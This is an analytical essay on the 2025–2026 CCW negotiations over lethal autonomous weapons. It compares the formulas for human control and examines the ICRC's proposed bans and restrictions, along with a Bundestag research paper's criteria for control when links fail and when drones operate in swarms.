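The prohibitions in the December draft mostly restate the law of war. The draft prohibits attacks on civilians and the use of any autonomous weapon that by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason. The clause most relevant to autonomy forbids use when the weapon's effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Under this clause, a commander who cannot foresee what a munition will do in a given town may not release it there, even if it performed well in tests.

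The November 2024 draft went further. According to Digital Watch, it prohibited using these systems without context-appropriate human control and judgement. By December 2025, the text described such control as "needed" to ensure compliance with international law. Under the earlier wording, a lack of control is itself a violation, whereas the later wording lets a state argue that a lawful attack shows there was enough control.

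The July draft also dropped a restriction on targets. The December draft would have had states confine a system to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked for a limit to "military objectives by nature", meaning things like tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, location or purpose. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A munition programmed to detect tanks will rarely hit a civilian object by mistake, but one programmed to detect that model of bus may hit a bus that stopped being a target ten minutes earlier. Without the restriction, both munitions are permissible in principle, subject to the ordinary law of war.

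The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the July draft did not contain. Human Rights Watch made the same request in its statement to the session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), but accepted that the ban could wait for negotiations. Both organisations urged states to adopt the July text even without such a ban.

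A paragraph in the December draft was deleted on the Thursday of the final week. It had said that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully. States could have kept a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures, but would have had to destroy those afterwards. The Chair explained in a session transcribed by the United Nations that some delegations rejected "shall" because it implies a treaty, but that the softer "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. The remaining prohibitions restrict how a state uses such a weapon but do not expressly stop it from building or selling one.

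### Control and human judgment

Putting "control" first changes what "human" describes. The word naturally covers both nouns in "human judgement and control" but only the second in "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch had asked states to attach "human" to both. Belgium reminded delegations that even "human judgment and control" was a concession by the many states that had first asked for meaningful human control.

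In the debate on these paragraphs, which the United Nations transcribed, Israel favoured the new order, arguing that the old phrase could be read to mean that people must control the system continuously while it operates. Britain added that human control is only one of the controls an armed force applies to its weapons, along with testing them and governing their use. Pakistan answered that people take all of these measures. People set the search area, limit the duration and keep the ability to switch the system off, it said, so a text that says only "control" could suggest that a machine can control itself. Pakistan's reading seems plausible, because Finland, arguing a different point that afternoon, referred to the "self-control of the system", by which it meant software that could call off an attack.

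In the rest of the paragraph, which was at least as important, the Chair proposed that human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" from the attack's anticipated effects that it will comply with the law. Norway objected that this made a determination before activation look sufficient. Such a determination sometimes is sufficient, but attackers have a duty of constant care, and changed circumstances may oblige them to think again. Pakistan feared that a good-faith determination would become a substitute for control, because a commander could satisfy the clause by concluding that the attack would be lawful, even if no one could restrain the weapon afterwards. Israel had the opposite objection, that the same words might require a human determination for each use, which the law of war does not demand.

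Ireland proposed closing the gap with a sentence under which control need not be constant or direct, but people must keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore and Finland considered the quoted words impracticable. Singapore gave the example of an air defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, when nobody could intervene meaningfully. Finland observed that every weapon has a point after which its user cannot abort the attack. Norway answered that the sentence does not require someone to be able to intervene at every instant, but that if the law requires a fresh judgement at some point, somebody must be able to apply it to the weapon at that point.

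Norway's interpretation is convincing, but it does not remove the disagreement. Where jamming is heavy, a commander may know before launch that no fresh judgement will reach the munition. Under the Irish wording, that is a reason not to release it if a fresh judgement is likely to be needed. A careful decision at launch might satisfy a requirement of care and diligence alone. Pakistan drew this distinction when it called care a standard of conduct and capacity an ability to act.

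### The measures that make up control

The December draft also listed measures states should use to ensure human judgement and control. A system had to operate under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations. Users had to be able to anticipate and control its effects, among other things by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of autonomous engagements. The system could not significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, and it had to allow timely deactivation or have a mechanism to destroy or disable it. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* records that the group had already agreed that states should limit targets, duration and scope.

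None of the measures contains a number. As the ICRC pointed out, they set no maximum area or flight time. The list therefore does not establish whether a four-hour search is too long, but it requires somebody to choose a limit, unless the list is optional. Delegations disagreed sharply about whether it is. Egypt, Pakistan and the ICRC treated the measures as requirements whose details vary with the situation. Australia could not support wording that required them in all circumstances, and Israel asked for "can include, where appropriate". Norway praised the Chair's opening sentence as clever because it stated neither that the measures were mandatory nor that they were optional. This ambiguity makes consensus easier but leaves weapons designers without a clear requirement.

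During the week the Chair suggested removing the limit on the number of engagements from the list, arguing that "scale of operation" already covered it. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted it back, because a cap forces the weapon to stop until somebody authorises it again. With only an area and a time limit, a group of munitions could destroy forty vehicles on one authorisation. China objected to more of the list than the United States did. It found the limits on duration and area too restrictive and wanted to keep only the limit on types of target.

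Belgium noticed a gap in the clause on mission parameters. If any human may authorise a change, an employee of the weapon's manufacturer could approve a new mission that the weapon itself proposed. In its statement for the record on the Friday, Turkey accepted the clause on the understanding that it does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a person authorised earlier.

A less conspicuous change concerns what operators must know. The December text required states to ensure, through testing and training, that the people using a weapon understood its capabilities, limitations and likely effects. On 3 September the Chair explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the revised text would require states to ensure only that these things *can be* understood. That is easier to comply with, but it seems to permit a state to use a well-documented weapon whose crew does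 not understand it. Somebody could understand the Patriot system that crews operated in 2003, so it might have met the revised requirement.

The December draft said that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible at all times for their decisions about these weapons, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed this. The draft also required states to ensure individual accountability through a human chain of command, suppress violations and have effective procedures for investigating incidents. To promote accountability, it said, states should provide understandable interfaces and adequate training. In September, the Chair amended two of the closing clauses to allow for states' differing legal obligations, and cut one of them to its essentials to avoid interfering in "internal matters". The adopted report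 still has a part on responsibility and accountability. These clauses assign responsibility to people in general, but they don't identify which person is accountable when an engineer, a commander and an operator each did part of the work.

### Who wanted the changes, and why

Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that states had considerably diluted three years of work in the last hours. According to Fersen's account of the interview, she named the definition and the safeguards for civilians. The text was not yet public. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that campaign groups were already criticising leading countries for stalling. A week later, Austria made a similar complaint to the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, saying that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental,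 and that important paragraphs had gone.

The drafts support the charge in substance, but they show that some of the losses happened earlier. The restriction on targets had been removed by July. The reversal of "human judgement and control" came up in consultations before the final session, and the Chair deleted the paragraph on manufacture and transfer on the Thursday morning. The exclusion for specific groups of targets narrows the definition, but "is capable of" keeps it broad.

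In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin (2026) cites two diplomatic sources who said that the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions to a draft that most countries supported. A senior diplomat told her that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Washington wanted something closer to guidelines than to a treaty, and formally approached at least six governments to win support. Le Poidevin adds that the disputed language included "lethality" and the section on human judgement and control.

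The United States argued that the law of war already governs these weapons, so the report should describe how people comply with it rather than invent a separate standard. The US delegate said that a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and steps to limit civilian harm are always necessary. Deactivating a weapon or intervening in its operation is sometimes not feasible, and the CCW's own protocol on mines qualifies such duties in the same way. The United States also wanted one clause strengthened. A draft required that users "can" limit a weapon's effects, which it considered too weak because the law obliges them to actually do so. It also proposed a new measure under which people would redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement where feasible.

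Russia objected more broadly, telling the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for any new preventive restrictions and that autonomous weapons have big advantages that could reduce harm. It accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. Turkey joined the consensus but stated that the words on control and human judgment create no standard beyond existing law, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

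### Three formulas and one munition

The formulas in this debate differ, although they sound alike and governments sometimes treat them as rough equivalents. Suppose a commander releases a munition to attack any self-propelled howitzer of a given type within a square ten kilometres on each side during the next two hours, without knowing how many howitzers are there or where they are. Under the September definition, this munition is an autonomous weapon because it selects which vehicle to attack within the category the commander chose.

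*Meaningful human control*, in the campaigners' original sense, means control over individual attacks. A commander who sets a target type, an area and a time must also know enough about each attack that will follow. The release fails this standard because nobody knows enough about each attack in a hundred square kilometres of farmland and villages. It could pass if the area were much smaller and the commander had just surveyed it, since the commander would then know roughly what stood next to any howitzer the munition might find.

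Under *context-appropriate human judgement and control*, the control required depends on where the munition is used. Over an empty desert, limits on area and time may be enough. Over a town, the same formula may require a video link and an operator who can abort, or may rule out releasing the munition. People must still exercise both judgement and control, so a commander who thought carefully but had no means of limiting the munition would not comply. The formula does not specify who decides what the context requires. In practice, the state that launches the munition will decide.

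*Appropriate levels of human judgment* comes from Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version requires that a system's design allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Unlike the other two formulas, this one requires judgement without mentioning control and applies first of all to the weapon's design. The commander's decision to send this munition to this area, at this time and against this type of vehicle can itself be the required judgement. Releasing it over the desert would therefore probably meet this standard. Releasing it over the town might too, in which case only the law of war could rule it out. The directive also requires a system that cannot finish its engagements within the intended time and area to break off or seek further input from an operator.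 But the directive binds only the department, which can rewrite it.

The phrase the expert group adopted falls between the second and third formulas. It keeps "control", which the American formula omits, but no longer requires that control to be human. A state that wants to release the munition over the town could argue that the preset square and the munition's own software supply the control, and that the commander supplied the judgement at launch. Norway would reject that argument, though it was prepared to accept the phrase.

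### Is flexibility a strength?

Supporters of a flexible formula can point out that no single level of involvement suits both a ship under missile attack and a munition over a town. A flexible formula can also require more human involvement in some contexts, as well as less in others. A formula that the United States, Russia, China and India can all accept has some chance of influencing the countries that build these weapons. Germany, which also wants a binding protocol, uses a flexible formula in its own military policy.

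Sri Lanka, however, warned that armed forces would invoke the operational context to lower the threshold of control. Jamming and heavy fire make it hard to keep a human involved, but such fighting also drives civilians onto the roads. The context may therefore seem to excuse the absence of a human when one is most needed. Australia, Israel and Turkey hold that the words on control add no obligation to existing law. If they are right, a state could breach the clause only by also breaching some other rule, and the clause would do no more than the law of war already does to prevent the release over the town.

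The second objection seems to me the stronger, and it is aimed more at making every measure optional than at flexibility. The amount of control required can vary with the situation while certain kinds of control remain compulsory. The American delegation accepted this for the three measures it considered always necessary. The ICRC would add that a human must be able to deactivate the weapon and must authorise any important change to its mission. So although the two sides argue over word order, they differ mainly about whether a commander may ever release a weapon that nobody can call back. Perhaps little would go wrong over the desert, but over the town the commander would be relying on a judgement that could be two hours old when the munition detects a howitzer parked beside a school.

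## The Red Cross warning of 18 November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the third day of the Review Conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published a warning to the governments meeting in Geneva. *Autonomous weapons* (2026) says in its headline that states "must act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force". The ICRC used the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control", although the expert group had settled on "control and human judgment" in September.

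The ICRC puts less weight on the phrase than the headline suggests. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, it said human control should guide how a treaty is drafted and interpreted, even if the treaty never listed human control as a requirement. The ICRC published its detailed proposals before the conference. They consist of two bans and a set of restrictions, and are intended to keep a commander in control of an attack without anyone having to approve each shot.

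### Why its reading of the law carries weight

The ICRC dates from 1863 and helped bring about the first Geneva Convention a year later. The Conventions now explicitly assign it tasks such as visiting prisoners of war, which it can do only if both sides trust its neutrality. It also maintains a study of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Military lawyers consult its commentaries on the Conventions.

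The ICRC cannot bind a government. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which first appeared in October 2025, accepts that states disagree about what existing law requires of these weapons. A government needs a better legal argument to reject the paper's claims about what the law already forbids, but it is free to decline the proposals for new rules.

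### What it asked for, and by when

In October 2023 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, jointly called on governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. They described the autonomous targeting of humans by machines as a moral line that nobody should cross (UN News, 2023). By March 2026, according to ThePrint, the expert group's Chair thought that governments would miss the deadline.

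Spoljaric and Guterres renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026, six days before the expert group's last session. The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* quotes their warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". According to Al-Monitor (2026), they also pointed out that many of the engineers who develop weapons had raised the alarm themselves. "This year must mark a turning point", they wrote in the text published by the ICRC. In 2023 they had wanted governments to finish negotiating by 2026, but now they wanted negotiations to start.

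The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a two-page paper from June, asks states to strengthen the Chair's rolling text, reaffirm the urgency of negotiations through a UN General Assembly resolution, and use the November conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol. The ICRC's August working paper added a date, asking for a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027. The conference ended without the "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" that the ICRC (2026) wanted.

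### Judging every strike before launch

The ICRC's legal argument for these requests is that the law of war requires a person to judge whether an attack is lawful, but an autonomous weapon may strike hours after anyone last made a judgement. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. It cites as precedent the CCW's mines protocol, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine. It acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins.

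If the ICRC is right, a commander must be satisfied before launch that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful. This covers whatever might trigger a strike, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active, including after changes the commander could reasonably foresee. A commander who sends a munition to search for howitzers for two hours would have to consider a howitzer alone in a field, one beside a school when lessons end, and one that has just stopped next to a bus queue. In an inhabited area, there would be too many such cases for anyone to consider them all.

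The ICRC's restrictions are meant to keep the possible strikes few enough for a person to judge in advance. A person still controls the attack by deciding to launch, but may launch only when they can understand the possible outcomes.

A government could try to avoid this argument by treating the whole two-hour search as a single attack. It could then justify one strike that killed too many civilians by the military benefit of nine others. The ICRC allows a commander to count this wider benefit only when the strikes serve a common objective, such as destroying the radars of one air defence system. Otherwise each strike must be proportionate on its own.

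### The two bans

The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Existing law forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. The ICRC argues that using a weapon with unpredictable output would be "tantamount to blind firing". The ban would apply to use as well as design, so a munition that recognises tanks reliably in daylight might still be unlawful to launch at night or in snow.

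The ICRC considers weapons that use machine learning, and some swarms, likely to fall under this ban. A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate with each other, and it may behave in ways nobody would expect from studying one machine.

It would also ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The main legal reason is that whether a person may be attacked depends on context and can change within seconds. In a war, a civilian who steals rifles from an army base to sell them is still protected from attack, but one who is taking them to the enemy loses that protection while doing so. Surrender is also hard to recognise because the law prescribes no single sign for it. Belgium and France regard a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a wish to negotiate. It may also be hard for a sensor to distinguish a soldier putting down a rifle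 from one about to raise it.

The law also forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. According to the ICRC, using a swarm that cannot recognise surrender or injury could break this rule, because the swarm would keep striking soldiers who were already out of the fight.

The position paper deliberately leaves ethics aside, but the ICRC has made an ethical case elsewhere. ICRC (2021) objects that these weapons replace human decisions about life and death with sensors, software and machine processes. L'Osservatorio's summary of the ICRC's work on ethics lists three concerns: the loss of human agency, the loss of human dignity and the erosion of moral responsibility. The dignity argument is that killing a person is so grave that another person should at least decide to do it. If a machine kills someone for matching a stored pattern, the victim is treated only as data, and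 nobody has considered whether that person should die.

### The restrictions

The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons that fall outside its two proposed bans, but only within limits. Most of these limits match how armed forces already use such weapons. Today's systems mostly attack missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians and under the supervision of someone who can intervene.

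The limit on targets would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, because their legal status is unlikely to change between launch and strike. Limits on area and duration would make the target's surroundings less likely to change in that time. A limit on scale would cap the number of engagements, which would limit the damage from a mistake in the launch decision or the software. The ICRC also wants someone to supervise the weapon and be able to deactivate it, "to the maximum extent feasible". Where that is not feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism that destroys or disables it. A ship's missile defences in an empty sea would meet all these requirements.

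The limit on situations is by far the strictest, because it would confine autonomous weapons to places with no civilians or civilian objects. Read literally, this rules out nearly all inhabited land, since a barn or a house is a civilian object. Armed forces could use the weapons at sea, in the air, in deserts and perhaps in a few areas cleared of everything civilian. The ICRC's reason is that civilian harm depends on who is near the target when the weapon strikes, which the commander cannot know at launch. But governments that accept the other limits could easily refuse this one. The ICRC seems to have recognised this, or at least to have had other priorities, because the two clauses it proposed adding in August concern the targeting of people and the limit on targets.

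The ICRC thinks a commander may sometimes have to choose a different weapon, even without a treaty. The duty of precautions covers steps that would have been feasible with another means of attack, so a commander who releases a munition that nobody can recall cannot use the weapon's features as an excuse. If a guided missile could have done the job, and someone could have diverted it from a school, the law may have required the commander to use the missile.

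### Can anyone measure predictability?

The ICRC wants users to be able to predict a weapon's effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty". It does not put a number on this, but testers can measure part of it. For example, they might show a munition 3,000 civilian trucks and find that it attacks none of them. If the tests were independent and the trucks resembled those the munition will meet in use, the testers could be 95 percent confident that it would attack fewer than about one civilian truck in 1,000.

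Whether that is good enough depends on the number of trucks. At an error rate of exactly one in 1,000, a munition that passes over two trucks in a desert has a 0.2 percent chance of attacking at least one of them. If it passes over 500 trucks on a busy road, and the errors are independent, the chance is about 39 percent. The same weapon can therefore be sufficiently predictable in one place and not in another. A test of the design alone would be inadequate, because the limits on area and time help determine whether the weapon is sufficiently predictable.

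A harder problem is that tests may not resemble war. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) points out that civilian systems whose failure could kill people already have to meet standards of predictability and reliability. Such standards would be a sensible starting point, but a weapon has to cope with more than natural hazards such as bad weather. An enemy will try to deceive its software by hacking it, feeding it false signals or disguising vehicles. The position paper concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Tests on an undisturbed range would not measure that difference, however many were run.

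The requirement that a weapon can be explained raises more difficulty than the requirement that it can be predicted. Engineers can test an image-recognition program thoroughly and know how often it errs without being able to explain why it took one particular shape for a tank. The ICRC's recommendation covers weapons that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict *and* explain, which suggests that a weapon failing any one of the three would be banned. Its executive summary has "or" instead, which could mean that only a weapon failing all three would be. A treaty would have to settle which reading applies, because the stricter one may ban weapons that use much of modern image recognition.

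The ICRC's case against machine learning is strongest for weapons that go on learning after launch, since nobody has tested the software that eventually selects the target. It is weaker for a program that engineers freeze before testing, which is still opaque but doesn't change its behaviour between the test and the attack. The effects of artillery are also known only as probabilities, so that uncertainty alone is not a sufficient objection to an autonomous weapon. But a gunner chooses the point around which the shells will scatter and knows roughly how widely they will do so, whereas an autonomous weapon's possible strikes are scattered over whatever happens to resemble its target.

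### What if the machine makes fewer mistakes?

If a future machine mistook protected people for lawful targets less often than soldiers do, a ban on using it to target people would lead to more deaths, many of them civilian. Supporters of the weapons can also argue that a machine doesn't need to protect itself, so it could let a suspicious person come closer when a frightened soldier would shoot.

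In its June paper, the ICRC replies that promoters often describe new weapons as more humane and precise, but that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought widespread devastation instead of better outcomes for civilians. This is a good reason to distrust such claims, but it isn't good evidence about how a hypothetical autonomous weapon would perform, because the harm in those wars also depended on other weapons and on what commanders chose to attack.

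The ICRC's points about surrender and swarms suggest a better reply, that an average error rate doesn't show who suffers the errors. Imagine that soldiers wrongly shoot five of every hundred protected people they encounter, and a machine wrongly shoots two. If nearly all of the machine's victims are people who surrendered in a way missing from its training data, anyone who surrenders that way will almost certainly be shot. Every copy of the software will also make the same mistake, whereas other soldiers may not repeat one soldier's error. Still, testers could look for such patterns, and engineers could correct them. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of violations. That judgement is about current machines and might not hold for better ones.

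Other arguments depend less on accuracy. The ICRC expects that weapons built to hunt people would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Human rights law allows the police to use force only as a last resort, and a weapon that attacks whoever fits a profile could hardly follow that rule. A careful army's low error rate also wouldn't protect people from a militia that chose its own profile. States have already banned some weapons that somebody could conceivably have used lawfully, including blinding lasers. The ICRC thinks such bans work best before armies field the weapon, because military powers are reluctant to give up a weapon before their potential enemies do.

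Only the dignity argument would apply in full to a machine that never made a mistake. Guterres appears to hold something like it, since he has called it "morally repugnant" for a machine to select and kill a person without human control and judgement, according to Al-Monitor. An obvious objection is that an artillery shell doesn't consider its victims either, and the gunner may never see them. A defender can answer that the gunner at least decided to fire on that place at that time. This difference is real, but it is a weak basis for a ban that might leave more civilians dead, since most people in a village under attack would presumably prefer the machine if it were more careful than the gunner.

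The case for the ban therefore depends mainly on the weapons' reliability and the risk that they will spread, and evidence could change the assessment of both. This favours adopting the ban early, because governments could relax it if the weapons proved reliable but would struggle to recover any they had already sold.

### Vehicles with people inside

The clause that the ICRC proposed in August would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents a person. It would not cover a munition that searches for the shape of a tank, even though attacking tanks will kill their crews, because the munition's trigger and target profile are based on the tank and not the people inside.

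The ICRC counts armoured personnel carriers as military by nature too, although their purpose is to transport soldiers. It would not let autonomous weapons target a civilian truck that the army has requisitioned for the same purpose. The 1997 mine ban similarly prohibits mines designed to be set off by a person but not those designed to be set off by a vehicle.

The line is clear in most cases, but two are harder. The ICRC lists enemy weapons among the objects that are military by nature, so a manufacturer could describe a munition that targets rifles as one aimed at objects. The words "otherwise represents one or more persons" would probably cover it, since someone is normally carrying a rifle that is moving across a field. The second case is a tank whose crew climbs out with raised hands. The crew is no longer a lawful target, but the tank still is, and a munition that recognises only the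 tank will still strike it. The ICRC's programme offers the crew some protection, because the commander has to take foreseeable surrenders into account and somebody must be able to call the weapon off where feasible. If nobody can, the crew's protection depends on a judgement made before they surrendered.

Soldiers in a personnel carrier would therefore have less protection from autonomous weapons than the same soldiers on foot. This difference makes sense if the ban is meant to prevent unlawful killings, because software can recognise an armoured vehicle far more reliably than a surrender. But the difference is hard to reconcile with the dignity argument, since the soldiers inside also die because a sensor reading matched a stored pattern. A government persuaded by that argument would have to ban autonomous attacks on crewed vehicles too, which the ICRC has not requested.

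## The Bundestag research paper on human control

While the ICRC was asking for new law, Nicole Gohlke, a Left Party member of the Bundestag, asked the German parliament's research service what the existing law of war requires. The main question was when a person's part in the decision to attack amounts to control that works in practice and satisfies the law. The research service completed its 23-page reply, *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), on 6 November, ten days before the Review Conference opened. Press reports made it public on 24 November, three days after the conference ended.

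The Bundestag's research service writes such papers for individual members, and they do not represent the Bundestag's view. A disclaimer leaves responsibility with the authors and the head of their unit, which covers international law, foreign affairs and security. The paper is not binding, so a court or a ministry would give it only as much weight as its arguments deserve.

At one point, the paper carelessly describes the Geneva talks as pursuing a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, citing the ICRC and Human Rights Watch. Both organisations had asked for that ban, but the Chair's July draft did not contain it. The paper is right about the politics, though. It calls a binding protocol rather unlikely because the United States and Russia opposed it.

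### What the law leaves open

The Bundestag research paper uses the usual definition of an autonomous weapon and does not treat such weapons as unlawful in principle. The law of war applies to them as it does to any other weapon.

According to the paper's conclusion, which the defence journalist Wiegold (2026) quotes at length in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen*, an attack must comply with the principles of the law of war "in the result", whether a person or a machine decided on it. How much human intervention this takes depends mainly on the state of the technology and the particular weapon's capabilities. The law does not prescribe which decisions a person must take part in, or to what extent.

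On this reasoning, human involvement is a means of complying with the law, and the amount required can fall as weapons improve. Suppose two air defence systems guard the same airport, and one reliably distinguishes cruise missiles from airliners while the other often confuses them. The crew of the unreliable system may have to check every target, but the law might require only that someone switch on the reliable one and watch for problems. People who think a human decision to kill is valuable in itself will not accept this. The ICRC would not fully accept it either, because it holds that a person must have judged every possible strike before launch, however good the weapon is.

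The duties of proportionality and precaution concern what an attacker expected and how much care they took, so an attack is not lawful merely because it turns out well. A commander who launches a munition blindly and happens to hit only enemy soldiers has still failed to take precautions. The words "in the result" can therefore only sensibly mean that the people and the machine together carried out every duty, including checking the target and breaking off if circumstances change. This makes the conclusion less permissive than it first appears, since an army that removes a person from one of these steps must be able to explain how the step still happens.

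That explanation is hardest to give for judgements that depend on circumstances at the moment of attack. The researchers accept that people can weigh some questions beforehand, but they see ethical and legal problems with decisions that someone has to make on the spot. They think autonomous weapons reach their limits when the legal weighing becomes complex. They also note that supporters of the weapons counter that they expect more precision, more speed and fewer human errors.

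### Five criteria without a treaty

If the law does not specify the human role, a commander needs another way to tell whether that role is sufficient. The Bundestag paper sets out five criteria for meaningful or effective control, which largely match the six conditions other writers use.

The first requirement is *information about the system, and an understanding of it*. For example, an officer about to send a munition against tanks near a village has to know that its camera confuses tanks with tracked excavators at dusk. *Foreseeability* also requires the officer to anticipate what the munition will do over this particular village this evening. If a builder has left an excavator by the church, even an officer who understands the weapon perfectly may be unable to foresee that the munition will strike it.

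*Effective means of intervention* adds to the requirement of *monitoring, with the possibility of stepping in*, because an operator may have a live picture and an abort button and still be unable to stop anything. If the picture arrives four seconds late and the final dive takes three, the operator sees the excavator only after the munition has hit it. Requiring effective intervention rules out this arrangement. It would also have been a useful test of the control held by the Patriot crews of 2003, who had the formal power to stop their weapons.

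The last criterion is the *attribution of responsibility*. In *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), the German government answered parliamentary questions from the AfD, an opposition party, including who would be responsible under international law if a software error led an autonomous system to attack civilians. The government replied that only an examination of the individual case could settle this. Such legal caution is normal when assigning blame after an attack, but commanders need to know before launch who is making the decision to attack.

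None of the five criteria deals separately with the target's surroundings or with limits on time and area. Foreseeability has to cover the surroundings, since nobody can foresee a strike's effects without knowing what is nearby. The limits on time and area reappear in the discussion of weapons that have lost contact with their operators.

None of the five criteria is a legal duty in its own right. No treaty on autonomous weapons contains them, and the researchers introduce them as proposals for putting human control into practice. The researchers also conclude that the law leaves the human role open, which means it cannot require all five criteria in every attack. A military could therefore fall short on one criterion without acting unlawfully. For example, a ship's crew may have no effective chance to stop an interceptor in its last seconds, yet the shot may be lawful.

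The criteria can still matter in a legal dispute. An officer who did not understand the munition will struggle to show that they took all feasible precautions, and an investigator could use the list to decide what to ask. But an unmet criterion would not be enough to establish a violation, and the investigator would still have to find a breach of the ordinary law of war. Turning the criteria into duties would require a treaty or a national rule.

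Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs (2021), in *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle*, found fairly broad agreement that people must keep a decisive role in killing, but no clarity about how to put the principle into practice. They saw this lack of clarity as one reason the international talks had stalled. The five criteria make the principle more specific, but they leave open how much of each is enough.

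### When the link breaks

When a weapon loses its data connection, people can no longer monitor it or intervene effectively, which are two of the five criteria for human control. The researchers do not think control requires these at every moment. In the passage that Wiegold quotes, they say that losing the ability to intervene or abort does not in itself defeat the principle of human control. If it did, nobody could lawfully launch a weapon that keeps operating after its link fails.

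The conditions are strict. The weapon may not work from a "generalised" target profile and must keep to a specific target that somebody identified beforehand. It may act alone only within an extremely small radius and for an extremely short time. When the time runs out or the weapon leaves the area, a reliable mechanism must deactivate it or bring it safely back to base. Its behaviour must also remain predictable if a sensor fails or circumstances change unexpectedly.

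Most of this passage uses the German verb form for reported speech, and it opens with "it is demanded, for instance". The researchers are therefore reporting demands from the wider debate. They have not found that existing law contains each condition, and a weapon that fails to meet one is not automatically illegal.

The conditions are easiest to apply when the operator has marked a tank and the link fails during the final dive. A person identified the target, and the munition has only seconds and a few hundred metres left to fly. Suppose instead that the link fails a minute earlier, the tank disappears behind a barn, and a tank of the same model comes out on the other side. To stay on the identified target, the software must determine whether this is the same tank, which is much harder than recognising its type. If it cannot, the strict condition requires the munition to break off the attack,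 even though this tank may be an equally lawful target.

If the operator marked nothing before the link failed, the condition is clearly not met. The munition would have to choose a target using a stored profile, and the passage excludes that kind of search.

Limiting the search radius has a large effect because the area shrinks with the square of the radius. A munition that may search within ten kilometres of a point covers about 314 square kilometres, while one limited to one kilometre covers about three. An officer can plausibly know what will happen in three square kilometres over the next two minutes. The larger circle may contain dozens of villages, and a short time limit only partly makes up for that.

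The end of the passage is more permissive. It would let armies use autonomous systems without continuous supervision if the "attack options" left to the weapon are limited in time and space. Somebody must also be able to predict events in the area with sufficient certainty, and to establish beforehand, with sufficient probability, that the attack will comply with the law. A weapon with options can choose between targets, so the passage no longer seems to describe a munition restricted to one marked tank. The paper also explains its requirement of a specific target as "categorical target specifications", although a category would be tanks in general rather than one particular tank.

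Whether the case involves an autonomous weapon at all depends on which reading is right. The expert group's September definition excludes a weapon if people have determined its specific target themselves. The strict reading therefore allows a weapon to continue without a link only if the expert group would not count it as autonomous. The permissive reading allows the weapon to choose its own target within a small, well-known area. This second reading fits better with the paper's general conclusion and resembles the ICRC's restrictions, except that it does not require the area to be free of civilians.

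The researchers add that a partly autonomous weapon usually crashes or destroys itself when it loses contact, depending on its programming. That prevents it from choosing another target, but an armed munition can still cause harm if it crashes into a village. Manufacturers are also selling weapons that continue after losing contact, so crashing or self-destructing may soon become less common.

### Several hundred drones at once

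The last page of the Bundestag paper discusses swarms, the second case in which the researchers think human control may be difficult. A lost link cuts the operator off from one weapon, but a swarm may stay connected and still have more machines than anyone can follow.

*Künstliche Intelligenz (KI) in den Landstreitkräften* (2019), a German army paper, describes such a battle in a fictional scenario. Enemy combat vehicles drive into a barrier of waiting drones. Several hundred drones take off within seconds, destroy the enemy's sensors and mark the vehicles so that other German weapons can hit them at any time. No officer could approve each of these actions. One person would need 100 minutes for 300 approvals at 20 seconds each, the time that Israeli officers reportedly spent on names from Lavender.

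Control over such a barrier has to come earlier and apply to the whole group. An officer can choose where to place it, what sets it off, which objects the drones may attack and when they must land. Someone can also keep a single command to recall them all. This is closer to laying a minefield than to flying 300 aircraft, except that the drones can move and be recalled.

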